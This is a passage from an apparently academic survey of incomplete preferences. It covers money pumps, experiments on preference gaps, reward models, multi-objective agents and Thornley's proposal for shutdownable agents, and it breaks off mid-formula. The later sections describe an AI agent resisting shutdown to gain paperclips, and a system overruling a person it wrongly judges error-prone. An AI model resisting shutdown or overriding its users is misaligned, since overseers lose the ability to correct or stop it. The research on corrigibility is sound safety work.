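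This is convincing for careers, but Gustafsson's own example of a gap involves an apple and an orange, which people can swap without any commitment. And if the musician now prefers music to law, her gap has closed, so her case cannot show that people whose gaps remain are safe from money pumps.

### The debate over coherence theorems

The money pump matters in AI safety because it bears on whether advanced systems will maximise expected utility. For about fifteen years, researchers have argued that they will, citing "coherence theorems" that supposedly show that an agent will pursue dominated strategies unless it maximises expected utility. A dominated strategy leaves the agent worse off than another available strategy in some respect it cares about and better off in none. The researchers expect capable systems to avoid such strategies.

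Thornley examined the theorems cited for the claim that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies, and found none that establishes it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and a similar one by Savage give conditions under which expected utility can represent preferences, but neither is about dominated strategies. "Dutch book" arguments do concern sure losses, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs. The closest is the complete class theorem, by which a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every circumstance some probability. But it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

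The case for completeness therefore rests on money-pump arguments, which depend on assumptions that people can reject. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. Multi-utility theorists want to keep transitivity and independence, but they cannot use Gustafsson's arguments to defend them.

### Whether agents fill their own gaps

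Even if an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid losses, it may have a reason to remove them. John Wentworth once argued that such agents need not pursue dominated strategies, but Wentworth and Lorell (2023) reject that view in *Why Not Subagents?*. They imagine two people, John and David, who share a pizza and can each veto any swap for a different one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John likes anchovy least and David likes it most, so the pair will never swap mushroom for anchovy or anchovy for pepperoni.

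John and David could both gain from a contract in which John stops vetoing the swap from mushroom to anchovy and David stops vetoing the swap from anchovy to pepperoni. If each promise takes effect only with a suitable probability, they will end up with anchovy as often as before, but with pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent has an incentive to fill such gaps in its preferences whenever it prefers one option to another and a third is unranked against both. Once no such gaps are left, a single utility function can represent its preferences.

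If this argument is right, incomplete preferences are only temporary in capable agents. The student would end up trading security against artistic expression at an exact rate, set partly by chance and partly by the offers she expected, not by any judgment about what the two are worth. The pluralist objection to a single scale would then apply to her final preferences. Any AI design that relies on gaps in a system's preferences, for instance to keep it willing to shut down, would also be at risk.

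Their argument applies to the student because it uses the same pattern as the small improvement argument. Suppose she is equally likely to start with plain law or with music, and has to make a plan before she finds out which. Someone will then offer her music if she has law, or improved law if she has music.

| Plan | Result, with even chances | Expected worth at w = 0.4 | Expected worth at w = 0.6 |
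|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | Law or music | 5 | 5 |
| Accept both | Music or improved law | 5.1 | 5.15 |
| Accept only music | Music either way | 6 | 4 |
| Accept only improved law | Law or improved law | 4.1 | 6.15 |

Wentworth and Lorell are right that she should not refuse both offers, since accepting both is better at every weight. But the other three plans are unranked against one another, so she can rule out refusing both without deciding how much security matters. In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley proposes a "Caprice Rule" that permits this. It forbids a sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good on every utility function and better on at least one. The agent may pick any remaining sequence.

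Wentworth and Lorell's argument also depends on several conditions. It assumes that John and David look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this inconsistency and suggest that it fits agents whose preferences come from a designer, evolution or training. Each party also needs compensation for the vetoes it gives up. The probabilities in the contract replace a side payment, but they may not satisfy both parties if they disagree about which offers are likely. Every relevant swap must have some chance of coming up, which may not hold when choices are irreversible. Readers added that contracts can be expensive and that bargaining can break down. For example, if a rescue boat has room for only one of two castaways, neither has a selfish reason to agree to the other's rescue.

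Thornley argues that an agent that knows which trades are coming can follow the Caprice Rule and miss nothing. An agent that does not know will never notice what it missed, so it has no reason to change its preferences. The remaining case is a far-sighted designer who sets a short-sighted agent's preferences, and this designer could choose to leave them incomplete. Wentworth answers that real agents can plan ahead without knowing exactly which trades they will get. Thornley replies that such agents can treat an uncertain offer as a lottery and apply the same rule.

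Wentworth also observes that in all of Thornley's examples the agent is indifferent between keeping its gaps and filling them. Thornley concedes that this is still a problem. He also accepts that an agent following his rule could fill its gaps gradually as it makes more choices, though he thinks the process might take a very long time or never finish.

Petersen and Wentworth disagree about whether an agent that follows such a rule still has gaps in any useful sense. Each of the three acceptable plans in the table matches what someone with complete preferences would do. For example, a student who accepts both offers acts as if she ranked improved law first, music second and plain law last. In the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objects that the agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as though its preferences were complete. He argues that this behaviour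 is what matters for safety.

Petersen replies that one choice does not reveal a preference. If the student can choose among law, improved law and music, she may pick either of the last two. If we called her indifferent between them, we would wrongly predict that she would always take a slightly better musical career over improved law.

Unforeseen options are harder for Petersen to handle, because each refusal rules out everything worse than the refused option, and over time the agent may come to act as if it had a preference where it has none. Petersen proves that this cannot happen if no new options appear, and that it is limited even if they do. The limit depends on sorting options into groups, so that two options are comparable exactly when they are in the same group. The agent then remains free to choose among at least as many options as there are groups.

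The student's careers do not fall into separate groups in this way. Plain law is comparable with the much better-paid legal career at (16, 0), and that career is comparable with music, but plain law and music are unranked. The same problem arises in any ordering where some option is better than two unranked ones, so Petersen's limit does not cover most of the preferences that pluralists describe. The limit fits an artificial agent better, if designers can keep the agent's options in separate groups.

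## Finding preference gaps in choices and in human feedback

Designers can build preference gaps into an artificial agent, but they have to infer a person's gaps from what the person chooses or says. This is difficult because people with gaps still make choices. If the student picks law over music, she may prefer law. She may also have been indifferent and picked at random, had a gap and picked at random, or preferred music and made a mistake.

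### What a small improvement reveals

If we ask the student many times and her answers vary, we can rule out a firm preference, but not the other explanations. We can get a better test from the small improvement argument. Suppose three people each choose law over music half the time. The first is exactly indifferent and never makes mistakes. The second has the student's range of weights on security, from 0.4 to 0.6, and tosses a coin whenever that range leaves two careers unranked. The third gives security a weight of exactly 0.5 but makes errors, so the probability of each choice is proportional to exp(βU), with β = 1.

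| Person | Law over music | Improved law over music | Improved law over law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Has a gap | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Error-prone | 50% | 56% | 56% |

Improving the legal career makes the indifferent person prefer it to the alternative, but the person with a preference gap still prefers neither. The error-prone person's choices also barely change, but this person is just as unreliable when choosing between the original legal career and the improved one, whereas the person with a gap always chooses the improved one.

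The test assumes that people make errors equally often whenever two options differ by the same amount in value. If they make more errors when comparing unlike things, as someone who holds the ignorance account would expect, a person with complete preferences could produce the same pattern as a person with a gap. The test also assumes that indifference is transitive. That may not hold for real people, since *Ever since Ellsberg* found gaps and intransitive choices in the same data.

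### Postponing, randomising and declining to answer

Economists have looked for further signs of a gap by giving people an alternative to choosing. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2006 design by Danan and Ziegelmeyer in which people could commit to a lottery, commit to a sum of cash, or wait a week and then decide between the two. Committing earned a small bonus. A person who is indifferent should commit, because either option with the bonus beats both options without it. Danan and Ziegelmeyer therefore interpreted a decision to wait as a sign of a gap.

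People knew the lottery's probabilities, so a gap of this kind would be in their tastes for risk, not in their beliefs. But a person with complete preferences might also wait if she expected to learn something during the week, such as how badly she needed the cash.

Costa-Gomes and colleagues studied postponement with goods instead of lotteries. In two experiments at the University of St Andrews, they showed 282 people all 26 possible menus of two or more headsets from a range of five. The headsets had similar prices, but some had better-known brands and others had better features. One group of 128 had to choose from every menu. The other 154 could answer "I'm not choosing now" and decide at the end. One person in four won a headset from a randomly selected menu, and winners who had postponed that choice paid £1 in the first experiment or 50p in the second.

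About 35% of the people who could postpone did so at least once, and on average they postponed nearly half of their choices. In the first experiment, people could try the headsets before their final decision, so they may have been paying for information. In the second experiment, people learned nothing new but postponed about as often.

Postponing is still a poor sign of a gap by itself, as Costa-Gomes and colleagues acknowledge. In the first experiment, 58 people postponed even when the menu had only one headset and there was nothing to compare. (The figures above leave these people out.) The pattern of a person's choices is more informative. One participant chose each of two headsets over the same two rivals, but postponed when the menu contained only the two favourites, and again when it contained all four. Someone would behave this way if they had a gap between the two favourites and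 chose only when one headset was at least as good as all the others on the menu. For 81% of the people who postponed, a model of this kind fitted better than a complete ranking did, although this is not a demanding test, because a complete ranking cannot explain any postponement.

Forcing people to choose also seemed to make them less consistent. Of those who had to choose, 57% never contradicted themselves, compared with 71% of those who could postpone. But people who make fewer choices have fewer chances to contradict themselves. When Costa-Gomes and colleagues corrected for how often random choices would be consistent, the difference shrank from 14 percentage points to about four. The effect was concentrated among people whose questionnaire answers showed they were indecisive. Only 47% of them were consistent when they had to choose, compared with 78% when they could postpone.

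Each headset was a sure prize, so these gaps look more like gaps in tastes than in beliefs, though people may have been unsure how the headsets would sound. A choice between a trusted brand and better features is also more like the student's conflict between security and artistic expression than a choice between lotteries is.

In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2019) asked people to choose between a lottery with known odds and a bet with unknown odds on the same two prizes, or to let a random device decide. About half of the participants used the device more than once. Indifference could explain one such answer but not several, because someone who finds one lottery exactly as good as the bet should prefer any lottery with better odds to the bet.

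Some people may like randomising, so Cettolin and Riedl ran a second experiment to distinguish this from a preference gap. A person who likes randomising will pay a small amount of money to do it, whereas a person with a gap will let chance decide but has no reason to pay for it. Among those who had used the device repeatedly, about half behaved as if they had incomplete preferences, about a third behaved as if they liked randomising, and the rest behaved in ways that fitted both explanations. Further experiments ruled out mistakes and regret as causes of the original pattern.

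These are gaps in beliefs. The lottery and the bet had the same prizes, so people could be unsure only about the odds. The result supports Bewley's theory, but it is not evidence that people have plural values.

Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, asked people directly about gaps in their preferences. They recruited 639 people online to compare gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble paid $14 if it was not a verb and $2 if it was. For each of 50 pairs, people could rank one gamble higher, rank the two "exactly the same", or answer that they did not know how they ranked them. To encourage honest answers, Nielsen and Rigotti used each person's rankings to predict what that person would choose in a new case, and paid them according to the prediction. They left "don't know" answers out of the calculation.

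Although 39% of people answered "don't know" at least once, such answers came up in only about 3% of all comparisons. Uncertainty about the word was not their main source. Gaps were only slightly more common among people who were unsure how likely a verb was (43%) than among people who were sure (36%). When Nielsen and Rigotti told about 300 new participants the exact probability, 37% still reported a gap.

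They conclude that the gaps come mostly from imprecise tastes. But the only prize was money, so having imprecise tastes here means being undecided about how much risk to take. None of these experiments asked people to choose between liberty and equality, or between friendship and a career. They show that some people have gaps even in simple choices, but not how common gaps are where basic values conflict.

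### Can people tell a gap from a tie?

Wang doubts that ordinary respondents can reliably distinguish incommensurable options from equally good ones. If they cannot, adding a "cannot compare" answer to a survey would produce data that nobody could interpret with confidence.

Some of Nielsen and Rigotti's results are reassuring. When they asked people to compare a gamble with itself, 93% ranked the two the same and fewer than 1% answered "don't know". People also tended to report ties between similar gambles and gaps between dissimilar ones, as the literature on hard choices would predict.

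But a tie between a gamble and its duplicate is the easiest kind to recognise. In a separate test with 200 people, Nielsen and Rigotti hid some of the payoffs. Two gambles both paid $14 if the word was not a verb, and different unknown amounts if it was. About half the participants ranked these gambles the same, and 36% did not know. Either answer is reasonable, so we cannot tell who used the categories correctly. Wang's doubt is harder to dismiss for moral questions, where there is no equivalent of comparing a gamble with itself. Researchers could check some answers by improving one option slightly and asking again.

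Other gaps may go unreported. Nielsen and Rigotti also had everyone compare the same gambles without the extra answers. In 14% of the cases where people had stated a strict preference, they now chose the other gamble. Nielsen and Rigotti interpret these reversals as signs of gaps that people did not know they had, and so attribute gaps to 95% of participants. Their main evidence is that the pairs with the most reversals also received the most "don't know" answers from other people. This is suggestive, but a difficult comparison could lead some people to make mistakes and others to report a gap. The share of people with gaps is 95% if we count reversals as gaps and 39% if we count them as errors.

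### Forced choices in a reward model

Developers who train AI systems on human feedback face the same problem when annotators have to pick one of two outputs. They usually assume that annotators choose like the error-prone person above, with rewards in place of utilities. Under this assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of choosing one output over another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Training adjusts the rewards to make the observed choices as probable as possible. Each choice counts as evidence that the chosen output has the higher reward, and conflicting choices are treated as noise.

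Suppose developers collect many answers from the person with a gap in the table above, in equal numbers for the three pairs. No set of rewards fits these answers exactly. She is evenly split between music and each legal career, which suggests that all three have the same reward, but she always chooses improved law over law. The best fit places music halfway between the two legal careers and predicts that she will choose improved law over music 68% of the time and over law 82% of the time.

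The model therefore turns her preference gaps into a ranking, with improved law first, music second and law last. Like Aumann's single utility function, this ranking keeps all her preferences but adds some she does not have.

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) examine how such a person looks to a learner. They assume that she has two utility functions, u₁ and u₂, and that when she has to choose between unranked options she compares them by the weighted average wu₁ + (1 − w)u₂. She cannot apply exactly the same weight every time, so w varies around a mean t with a small standard deviation τ. The probability that she chooses x over y is then approximately

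Φ((ū(x) − ū(y)) / (τ|d₁ − d₂|)),

where ū is the weighted average at w = t, d₁ and d₂ are x's leads over y on the two utility functions, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This has the same form as a common model of a person who has one utility function and makes random errors. A learner that does not allow for gaps will therefore take her to be boundedly rational, meaning that she has complete preferences but follows them imperfectly. In fact she has made no mistakes.

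The denominator measures how noisy her choices appear, and it is large when the two values favor different options. If t = 0.5 and τ = 0.05, the denominator is 1 for law against music but only 0.025 for improved law against law. She will choose improved law over music about 60% of the time, and improved law over law almost always.

The noise therefore contains some information about her gaps. A model that lets the amount of noise differ between pairs could show that her answers vary mainly where her values conflict, which a model with the same noise for every pair cannot do. Even the more flexible model's results could be misleading, because annotators may also answer erratically when outputs are long or hard to understand.

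Benavoli and colleagues mainly study what a system does after drawing the wrong conclusion about a person's preferences. In their assistance game, the system can carry out an action it recommends, do nothing, or let the person decide. If the system is certain of her utilities and believes that she makes errors, letting her decide is never its best option. Forced comparisons could therefore lead a system to overrule someone who was merely torn between options. If she is rational and can report that options are incomparable, and the system keeps a separate payoff for each of her utility functions, letting her decide is never dominated.

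They conclude that alignment has to abandon completeness. Their result is narrower, because a system that is uncertain about a person's utilities may do best to let her decide even if it thinks she makes errors. The result also depends on how people settle conflicts. Someone who always settled them in favour of security would give consistent answers, and a learner would see a firm ranking with no noise.

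Benavoli and colleagues also describe how a system could learn several utility functions from people who may select more than one option from a menu. The simulated person in their example selects every option that is best on at least one of two functions. After 100 such choices, the learner recovers both functions well enough to reproduce her choices. A real person, however, could also select two options because she has a single utility function and cannot detect small differences.

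### Learning several priorities from one person

Flanigan and Si model the conflict of values within a person. She judges a decision rule, such as a policy for allocating kidneys, by several weighted priorities, each of which ranks all the rules completely. When she compares two outputs in a particular case, the priorities that favour one add up to a score s⁺ and those that favour the other add up to s⁻. Her state depends on two thresholds, τᵣ and τₖ.

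- She is indifferent if s⁺ + s⁻ is below τᵣ, as when a runaway trolley will hit either a plastic bag or an old sandwich.
- She is in conflict if s⁺ + s⁻ is at least τᵣ but the scores differ by less than τₖ times their sum, as when she must choose between her mother and 1,000 strangers.
- Otherwise she favours the output with the higher score.

Conflict in this sense closely matches a preference gap. If the student gives security and artistic expression equal weight and τₖ is 0.2, she is in conflict between law and music until law's security score reaches 15, just as she was with weights from 0.4 to 0.6. Indifference here is broader than in the standard theory because it includes any difference too small to matter. With a high enough τᵣ, the student would be indifferent between law and improved law, so the small improvement test would not work.

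The Bradley–Terry model is a special case in which both thresholds are zero and which option a priority supports in one case never depends on what happens in others. Many common priorities violate the second condition. Suppose a rule must give each of two equally valuable goods to Ana or Ben, and a person wants Ana and Ben each to receive something. Whether Ana should get the first good then depends entirely on who gets the second. If we ask only about the first good, this priority supports both answers equally and doesn't affect the person's choice.

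Flanigan and Si prove that no number of forced comparisons of this kind can reveal the weight of such a priority. If the person cares a great deal about equality and slightly about her relative Ana, the learner will detect only the concern for Ana. It will then recommend giving Ana both goods, which is almost the worst rule by the person's own standards. Preference gaps don't cause this failure, and letting the person say she was undecided would not reveal that equality was the reason. Finding that out requires questions about whole rules or about her priorities themselves.

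To study conflict separately, Flanigan and Si simulated people who choose among candidates by giving a weight to each of five features. When undecided, these people tossed a coin, followed their most important priority, or favoured the candidate most like themselves, but the learner assumed that they always had a preference. Its estimates of the weights were wrong by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. On average, its choices lost only 0.5% to 2.6% of the value at stake in a typical decision, but in the worst cases they lost 17% to 39% of the largest amount at stake in any decision. Forced comparisons may therefore do little harm to a system's ordinary choices but still distort its estimates of what people value.

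When people could report indecision and both thresholds were 0.4, the learner's total error in the weights fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions and was 0.014 by 100 questions. With forced answers, the error after 100 questions was 0.16, even though these simulated people answered exactly as the learner assumed. Discarding the undecided answers gave an error of 0.34, because the discarded cases were not a random sample. Forced answers did better only when people were undecided about nearly everything.

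Asking people to report conflict and indifference separately, rather than give a single answer of "undecided", made almost no difference. Wang's doubt therefore matters less for learning weights than for describing a person's values. A learner given each candidate's features can often infer whether an undecided answer reflects a strong conflict or a trivial difference. In practice, however, a learner may lack information about which features matter to people.

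There is some evidence that people would use such an answer. Flanigan and Si reviewed transcripts of interviews in which 20 people each made three decisions about who should receive a kidney. They found signs of indecision, such as going back and forth or expressing discomfort, in 18 of them. They also cite a 2021 study by McElfresh and colleagues, in which participants often chose an explicit "undecided" answer to questions about kidneys. Decisions about kidneys are closer than gambles or headsets to the cases pluralists describe. But hesitation doesn't prove there is a gap, since people can find a decision painful and still know which option they prefer.

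For language models, Flanigan and Si cite Liu and colleagues (2024), who added ties to the usual reward model and found that ignoring ties makes learning less accurate. But a model with ties still gives every output a single reward, so it cannot represent preference gaps.

The simulated people reported their indecision accurately, apart from some noise, whereas real annotators might answer "undecided" to save effort. The learner also chose its own questions, and the benefit may be smaller for a learner that cannot. Flanigan and Si propose first asking people to state their priorities, in text or through structured questions, and then using comparisons to estimate the weights. This would keep some of the reasons that a preference ordering leaves out, but someone would have to translate a statement such as "avoid disproportionate harm" into a formula, and people may not know which formula they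 mean.

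## AI agents with several objectives or deliberately incomplete preferences

Once designers have learned a person's several priorities, they still have to build an agent that acts on them. Some agents receive a separate reward for each objective, but most of these still end up ranking every option. Some researchers want to leave gaps in an agent's preferences because an agent with suitable gaps may have no motive to resist shutdown, a reason unrelated to plural values.

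### The dispute over scalar reward

In "Reward is enough" (2021), the computer scientists David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that maximising a scalar (single-number) reward in a rich environment is enough to produce perception, language, social intelligence and general intelligence. Peter Vamplew and colleagues disagreed in "Scalar reward is not enough" (2022), arguing that scalar rewards cannot account for some features of natural and artificial intelligence, and that even when they produce capable agents, those agents may behave unsafely or unethically.

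The two papers partly addressed different questions. An agent can become extremely capable by maximising a number that leaves out much of what people care about, so building capable agents would not resolve the worry about alignment. Bowling and colleagues later made the dispute more precise by proving which axioms a goal must satisfy for a scalar reward to represent it. Since then, the main question has been whether people's goals satisfy these axioms, and the one pluralists doubt is completeness.

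AI developers have moved towards using several objectives, but they still usually combine them into a single number. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) surveys methods for training language models on several rewards at once, including one that trades off 19 objectives, such as honesty, verbosity and safety. But Wang points out that developers usually settle such trade-offs during training, when they build a scalar reward model. Wang gives the examples of the language model DeepSeek-R1 and Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model to follow written principles.

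### How several rewards become one choice

An agent with a vector-valued reward adds up its rewards for each objective separately, often giving later steps less weight, so each policy (a rule for acting in every situation) has a list of totals. Two policies might score (10, 0) and (0, 10), like the student's careers in law and music, and the lists alone don't determine which to follow. According to Vamplew and colleagues, researchers often assume a utility function that turns each list into a single number.

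The simplest such function is a weighted sum, which makes the problem equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning. Wang describes how self-driving cars choose a path this way. The planner adds up weighted costs for safety, comfort, progress, lane position and energy use, and takes the path with the lowest total. Engineers set the weights by trying them out in test scenarios, and nobody claims the result is a defensible ethical judgment about how to distribute risk.

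A weighted sum can also miss the behaviour people want. As with the student's compromise career, no weights would select a third policy scoring (4.9, 4.9). A designer who wants balance can use a non-linear function, such as the smaller of the two totals, which gives the compromise 4.9 and the other two policies 0. The agent must apply this function to the totals, not to each step. If a policy earns (10, 0) on one day and (0, 10) on the next, the smaller number is 0 on both days, but the smaller of the two totals is 10.

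The same methods work when each entry in the list stands for a person. Vamplew and colleagues discuss a function that sorts people's scores and gives the lowest score the most weight. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, an outcome that gives two people 5 and 4 is worth 4.3, while one that gives them 8 and 2 is worth 3.8. This protects the worse-off person, but the weights still fix exactly how much the better-off person must gain to offset a given loss to the worse-off one. Any function that assigns one number to each policy makes preferences over policies complete again, whether or not it is a weighted sum.

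An agent can postpone this step by learning a Pareto front, the set of policies that no other policy dominates. Vamplew and colleagues describe an agent by Harland and colleagues that learns such a set, follows one policy from it and watches how a human user reacts. If the user seems displeased, the agent apologises, revises its estimate of the user's preferences and switches to a policy that fits them better. It can switch without retraining, but each revised estimate again favours some policies over others.

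Wang illustrates a Pareto front with the allocation of donated livers. Offering livers to the sickest patients anywhere in the country reduces regional inequality but increases transport time and the risk of damage to the organ. Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of allocation rules, recorded deaths, regional differences in access, transport distance and other results for each, and removed the rules that another rule dominated. They left the choice among the remaining rules to policymakers. Once adopted, a rule ranks all the patients whenever a liver becomes available. It therefore applies a fixed trade-off between equality and lives saved, even if the policymakers had no settled view about how the two compare.

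Strict priority among objectives avoids exchange rates between them. It still ranks every pair of different vectors, as in the lexicographic comparison of law and music, so preferences remain complete even without a single scale.

People can also reintroduce a single scale when they interpret an agent's behaviour. Bontempi (2025), in *Ethics2vec*, accepts that values such as human life and the cost of treatment may be incommensurable, but proposes a way to recover the weights implicit in what an agent does. Suppose developers train a self-driving car in the Arizona desert, and a driver in Naples, where there are many more pedestrians, accepts how it drives. Bontempi infers that the driver puts a lower weight on human life than the designers intended. This assumes that any behaviour the driver accepts is optimal for some weighted sum of her own criteria. A driver with preference gaps might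 accept the car's behaviour only because she prefers no available alternative, in which case her acceptance doesn't reveal an exact weight.

In practice, most algorithms for vector-valued rewards are efficient for only a few objectives, and most research uses two to four. Vamplew and colleagues note that one well-known psychological theory of basic values would require ten.

### What a Pareto front cannot show

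A Pareto front contains both law at (10, 0) and music at (0, 10), because each is better on one value. Wang argues that it would contain both whether a person had a preference gap between them, thought them equally good or clearly preferred one. For instance, a shopper might be indifferent between a basket with 3 apples and 4 oranges and a basket with 1 apple and 7 oranges. Neither basket dominates the other, and neither would if the shopper had a gap instead. Wang's example of a clear preference is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. If cake is one of the objectives, an algorithm still keeps both options on the front.

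Weighting the objectives does not help, because a weighted sum makes every pair of options comparable and so leaves no gaps in the agent's preferences. Wang concludes that agents built to optimise cannot identify hard choices, and calls this the Identification Problem. We also cannot treat an agent's hesitation as a sign of incommensurability, because a reinforcement learning agent or language model may spread its probability evenly over several actions when it lacks information or when the actions are equally good.

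Language models seem to be an exception, since they can describe a choice as hard. Wang replies that a language model asked to choose between Lisbon and Barcelona is predicting text and playing a decision-maker, without weighing any objectives of its own. This reply is unconvincing for agents that act. If a language model books the flight, it has in effect made the choice, and if it can reliably predict which choices its user would find hard, it can warn her first. Wang's practical doubt is stronger, since a model would have to learn to make such predictions from data that rarely distinguish gaps in preference from ties.

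It is less obvious why an agent needs to identify hard choices at all. Wang suggests that we would distrust Sartre's student if he had decided without difficulty between the Free French and his mother, and that we may distrust AI agents for the same reason. Yet people have long let ordinary software make choices for them without expecting it to identify the hard ones. Wang replies that AI agents are more general and that people supervise them less closely. Distrust alone does not show that an agent decides badly. A more concrete problem is that a user who receives a confident recommendation may never learn that her own values did not settle the choice.

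### Reward models that have to agree

Wang proposes giving an agent several scalar reward models, each with a different permissible set of weights. If all the models rate the same option higher, the agent prefers it. If they all rate two options exactly equal, the agent is indifferent, and if they disagree, it classifies the choice as hard. This is a multi-utility representation in software. In the usual machine-learning ensemble, the agent follows the models' majority vote, which would hide the disagreement Wang wants to detect.

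Two models are enough for the student, one with a weight of 0.4 on security and the other with 0.6. They rank law and music differently, even after a small raise for lawyers. With more objectives, designers would need one model for each corner of the set of permissible weights.

Wang presents this as a conceptual sketch and has not tested it. One difficulty is that learned reward models also disagree because they come from different samples of data or contain errors. Such disagreement shows the agent's uncertainty about what a person wants rather than a gap in the person's preferences. Wang assumes that no single set of weights is correct, but the agent would make the same comparisons if one set were correct and unknown. When the agent classifies a choice as hard, that classification can therefore be no more reliable than the designers' judgment about which weights are permissible.

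Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2019), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, use Chang's idea of parity to argue that developers should settle hard choices together with the people a system affects. They discuss a test in which the American Civil Liberties Union used Amazon's facial recognition system, Rekognition, to compare photographs of members of Congress with a set of arrest photographs. The system wrongly matched some members, 40% of whom were people of colour. Amazon replied that the testers had set the confidence threshold lower than it recommended for such a sensitive task.

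A higher threshold would produce fewer false matches but miss more true ones, so even this technical setting involves a trade-off between values. Dobbe and colleagues recommend giving affected people ways to object during design, training and deployment. They could then influence the trade-offs before the system acts, which matters when it has to act too quickly to consult anyone.

### Deferring, picking or resolving

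Wang describes three ways an agent can respond when it identifies a hard choice. It can ask a person, pick at random, or resolve the choice by forming a preference through deliberation. To resolve the choice, the agent has to change so that it no longer finds the choice hard. People can do this by reordering their priorities, but according to Wang, no known technology lets an AI agent change its objectives in a similar way, which Wang calls the Resolution Problem. Some systems do modify their own reward models, but they follow learning procedures that people designed for human purposes.

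Chang recommends keeping a person in the loop. Wang accepts this for slow and infrequent decisions but not for driving or algorithmic trading, where handing over every hard choice would defeat the purpose of automation and could be dangerous. Picking at random is fast, uses few resources and may be fair, but Wang thinks it is inappropriate for some serious choices. Randomising also breaks the causal link between an agent's internal states and what it does, so Wang suggests that it partly releases the agent from responsibility. This would be a reason to want agents that resolve hard choices if AI agents could be held responsible, but most philosophers doubt that they can. Even if they could, an agent could be responsible for deciding to randomise.

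Wang does not conclude that designers should build agents that can resolve hard choices. Agents that change their own objectives might come to pursue harmful ones, and people would find their decisions harder to explain. It also matters whose choice it is. When Sartre's student resolves his choice, he partly decides what kind of person to be. An assistant that changed its own priorities and then chose for him would not have decided that on his behalf. An agent should therefore usually leave serious personal choices to the person, though it can pick when little is at stake. For urgent decisions with serious consequences for other people, an agent that rewrites its own priorities seems more worrying than one that follows a rule people agreed on beforehand.

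### Preferences only between lives of equal length

Deferring to people helps only if an agent lets them overrule it or switch it off. The shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to cause or prevent that press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes to solve this problem with incomplete preferences.

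An agent's trajectory is everything it does and encounters before shutdown. If its preferences are complete, it can be neutral between a short and a long trajectory only when the two are exactly equally good. The slightest improvement to the long one gives it a reason to resist shutdown, and the slightest improvement to the short one gives it a reason to seek shutdown. If the agent instead has a gap in its preferences, it still has no preference between the two after such an improvement. Thornley therefore wants agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). Such an agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths.

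The agent's goals need not be good. Thornley's example is an agent that cares only about paperclips. Among trajectories of the same length, it prefers those with more paperclips, but it has no preference between making one paperclip in a short trajectory and a million in a longer one. Thornley defines an agent as preferring one option to another if it would always choose that option, and as lacking a preference if it would choose between them at random.

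An agent that chose its trajectory length at random might resist shutdown half the time, which sounds dangerous. Thornley replies that real agents never know exactly how long they will run. Resisting shutdown only changes the probabilities of different lengths, and a competent agent gives every possible length some probability whatever it does. It therefore chooses between lotteries that cover the same lengths, and POST allows it to have preferences between those.

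To work out what such an agent prefers, Thornley adds the principle that an agent with no preference between several lotteries should not accept a loss within them just to change how likely each one is. Suppose an ice cream shop picks your flavour by spinning a wheel, and you have no preference between any of the flavours on it. You would not pay the seller a dollar to make one flavour more likely. Applied to trajectory lengths, the principle gives the condition Thornley calls Neutrality: the agent never accepts a loss to make some lengths more likely and others less likely.

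Suppose the paperclip agent can spend one paperclip's worth of effort on resisting shutdown.

| | Chance of short trajectory | Paperclips if short | Chance of long trajectory | Paperclips if long | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 90% | 1 | 10% | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 10% | 0 | 90% | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown. A neutral agent compares resisting with allowing shutdown separately for each length, finds that allowing it yields one more paperclip at both lengths, and so allows it. It acts as if it could not change its chance of being shut down at any moment.

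Gaps alone would not produce this result. Suppose the student has a 10% chance of a career in law and a 90% chance of one in music, and can reverse these chances by giving up 0.1 units of worth. Doing so raises her expected worth from 4.2 to 5.7 if security has a weight of 0.6, and lowers it from 5.8 to 4.1 if the weight is 0.4. Multi-utility theory leaves the two lotteries unranked, so she may reverse the chances. An agent with gaps of this kind between short and long trajectories could likewise accept a loss to avoid shutdown. The result therefore also depends on Thornley's principle about costs, which goes beyond what the ice cream example supports for people whose values conflict.

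No set of expected utility functions can represent the paperclip agent's preferences, because they violate independence. The agent has no preference between one paperclip in a short trajectory and two in a long one. Suppose each option is mixed with the same lottery, so that there is an 80% chance of the option and a 20% chance of the lottery, which is equally likely to give no paperclips in a short trajectory or three in a long one. The agent prefers the first mixture, because it has the higher average at both lengths (about 0.9 against 0 in short trajectories, and 3 against 2.1 in long ones). Thornley's proposal belongs to the same broad family as Aumann's and Bewley's theories, but it is not an application of either.

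Neutrality rules out resisting shutdown only when some way of allowing shutdown is at least as good at every trajectory length and better at one. A neutral agent may resist if doing so leaves it no worse off, or better off, at every length. Another worry is that capable agents would complete their preferences to avoid money pumps. Thornley answers that they can instead avoid them by making a plan and sticking to it.

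### Training and tests

Ordinary training tends to remove gaps of this kind. If an agent can always tell what state it is in, some policy that involves no random choice will earn the highest possible reward. To make random choice pay, Thornley and colleagues devised a reward function called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent goes through the same task many times without being able to remember how long its earlier trajectories were. On run i, a coin of value c earns

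λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

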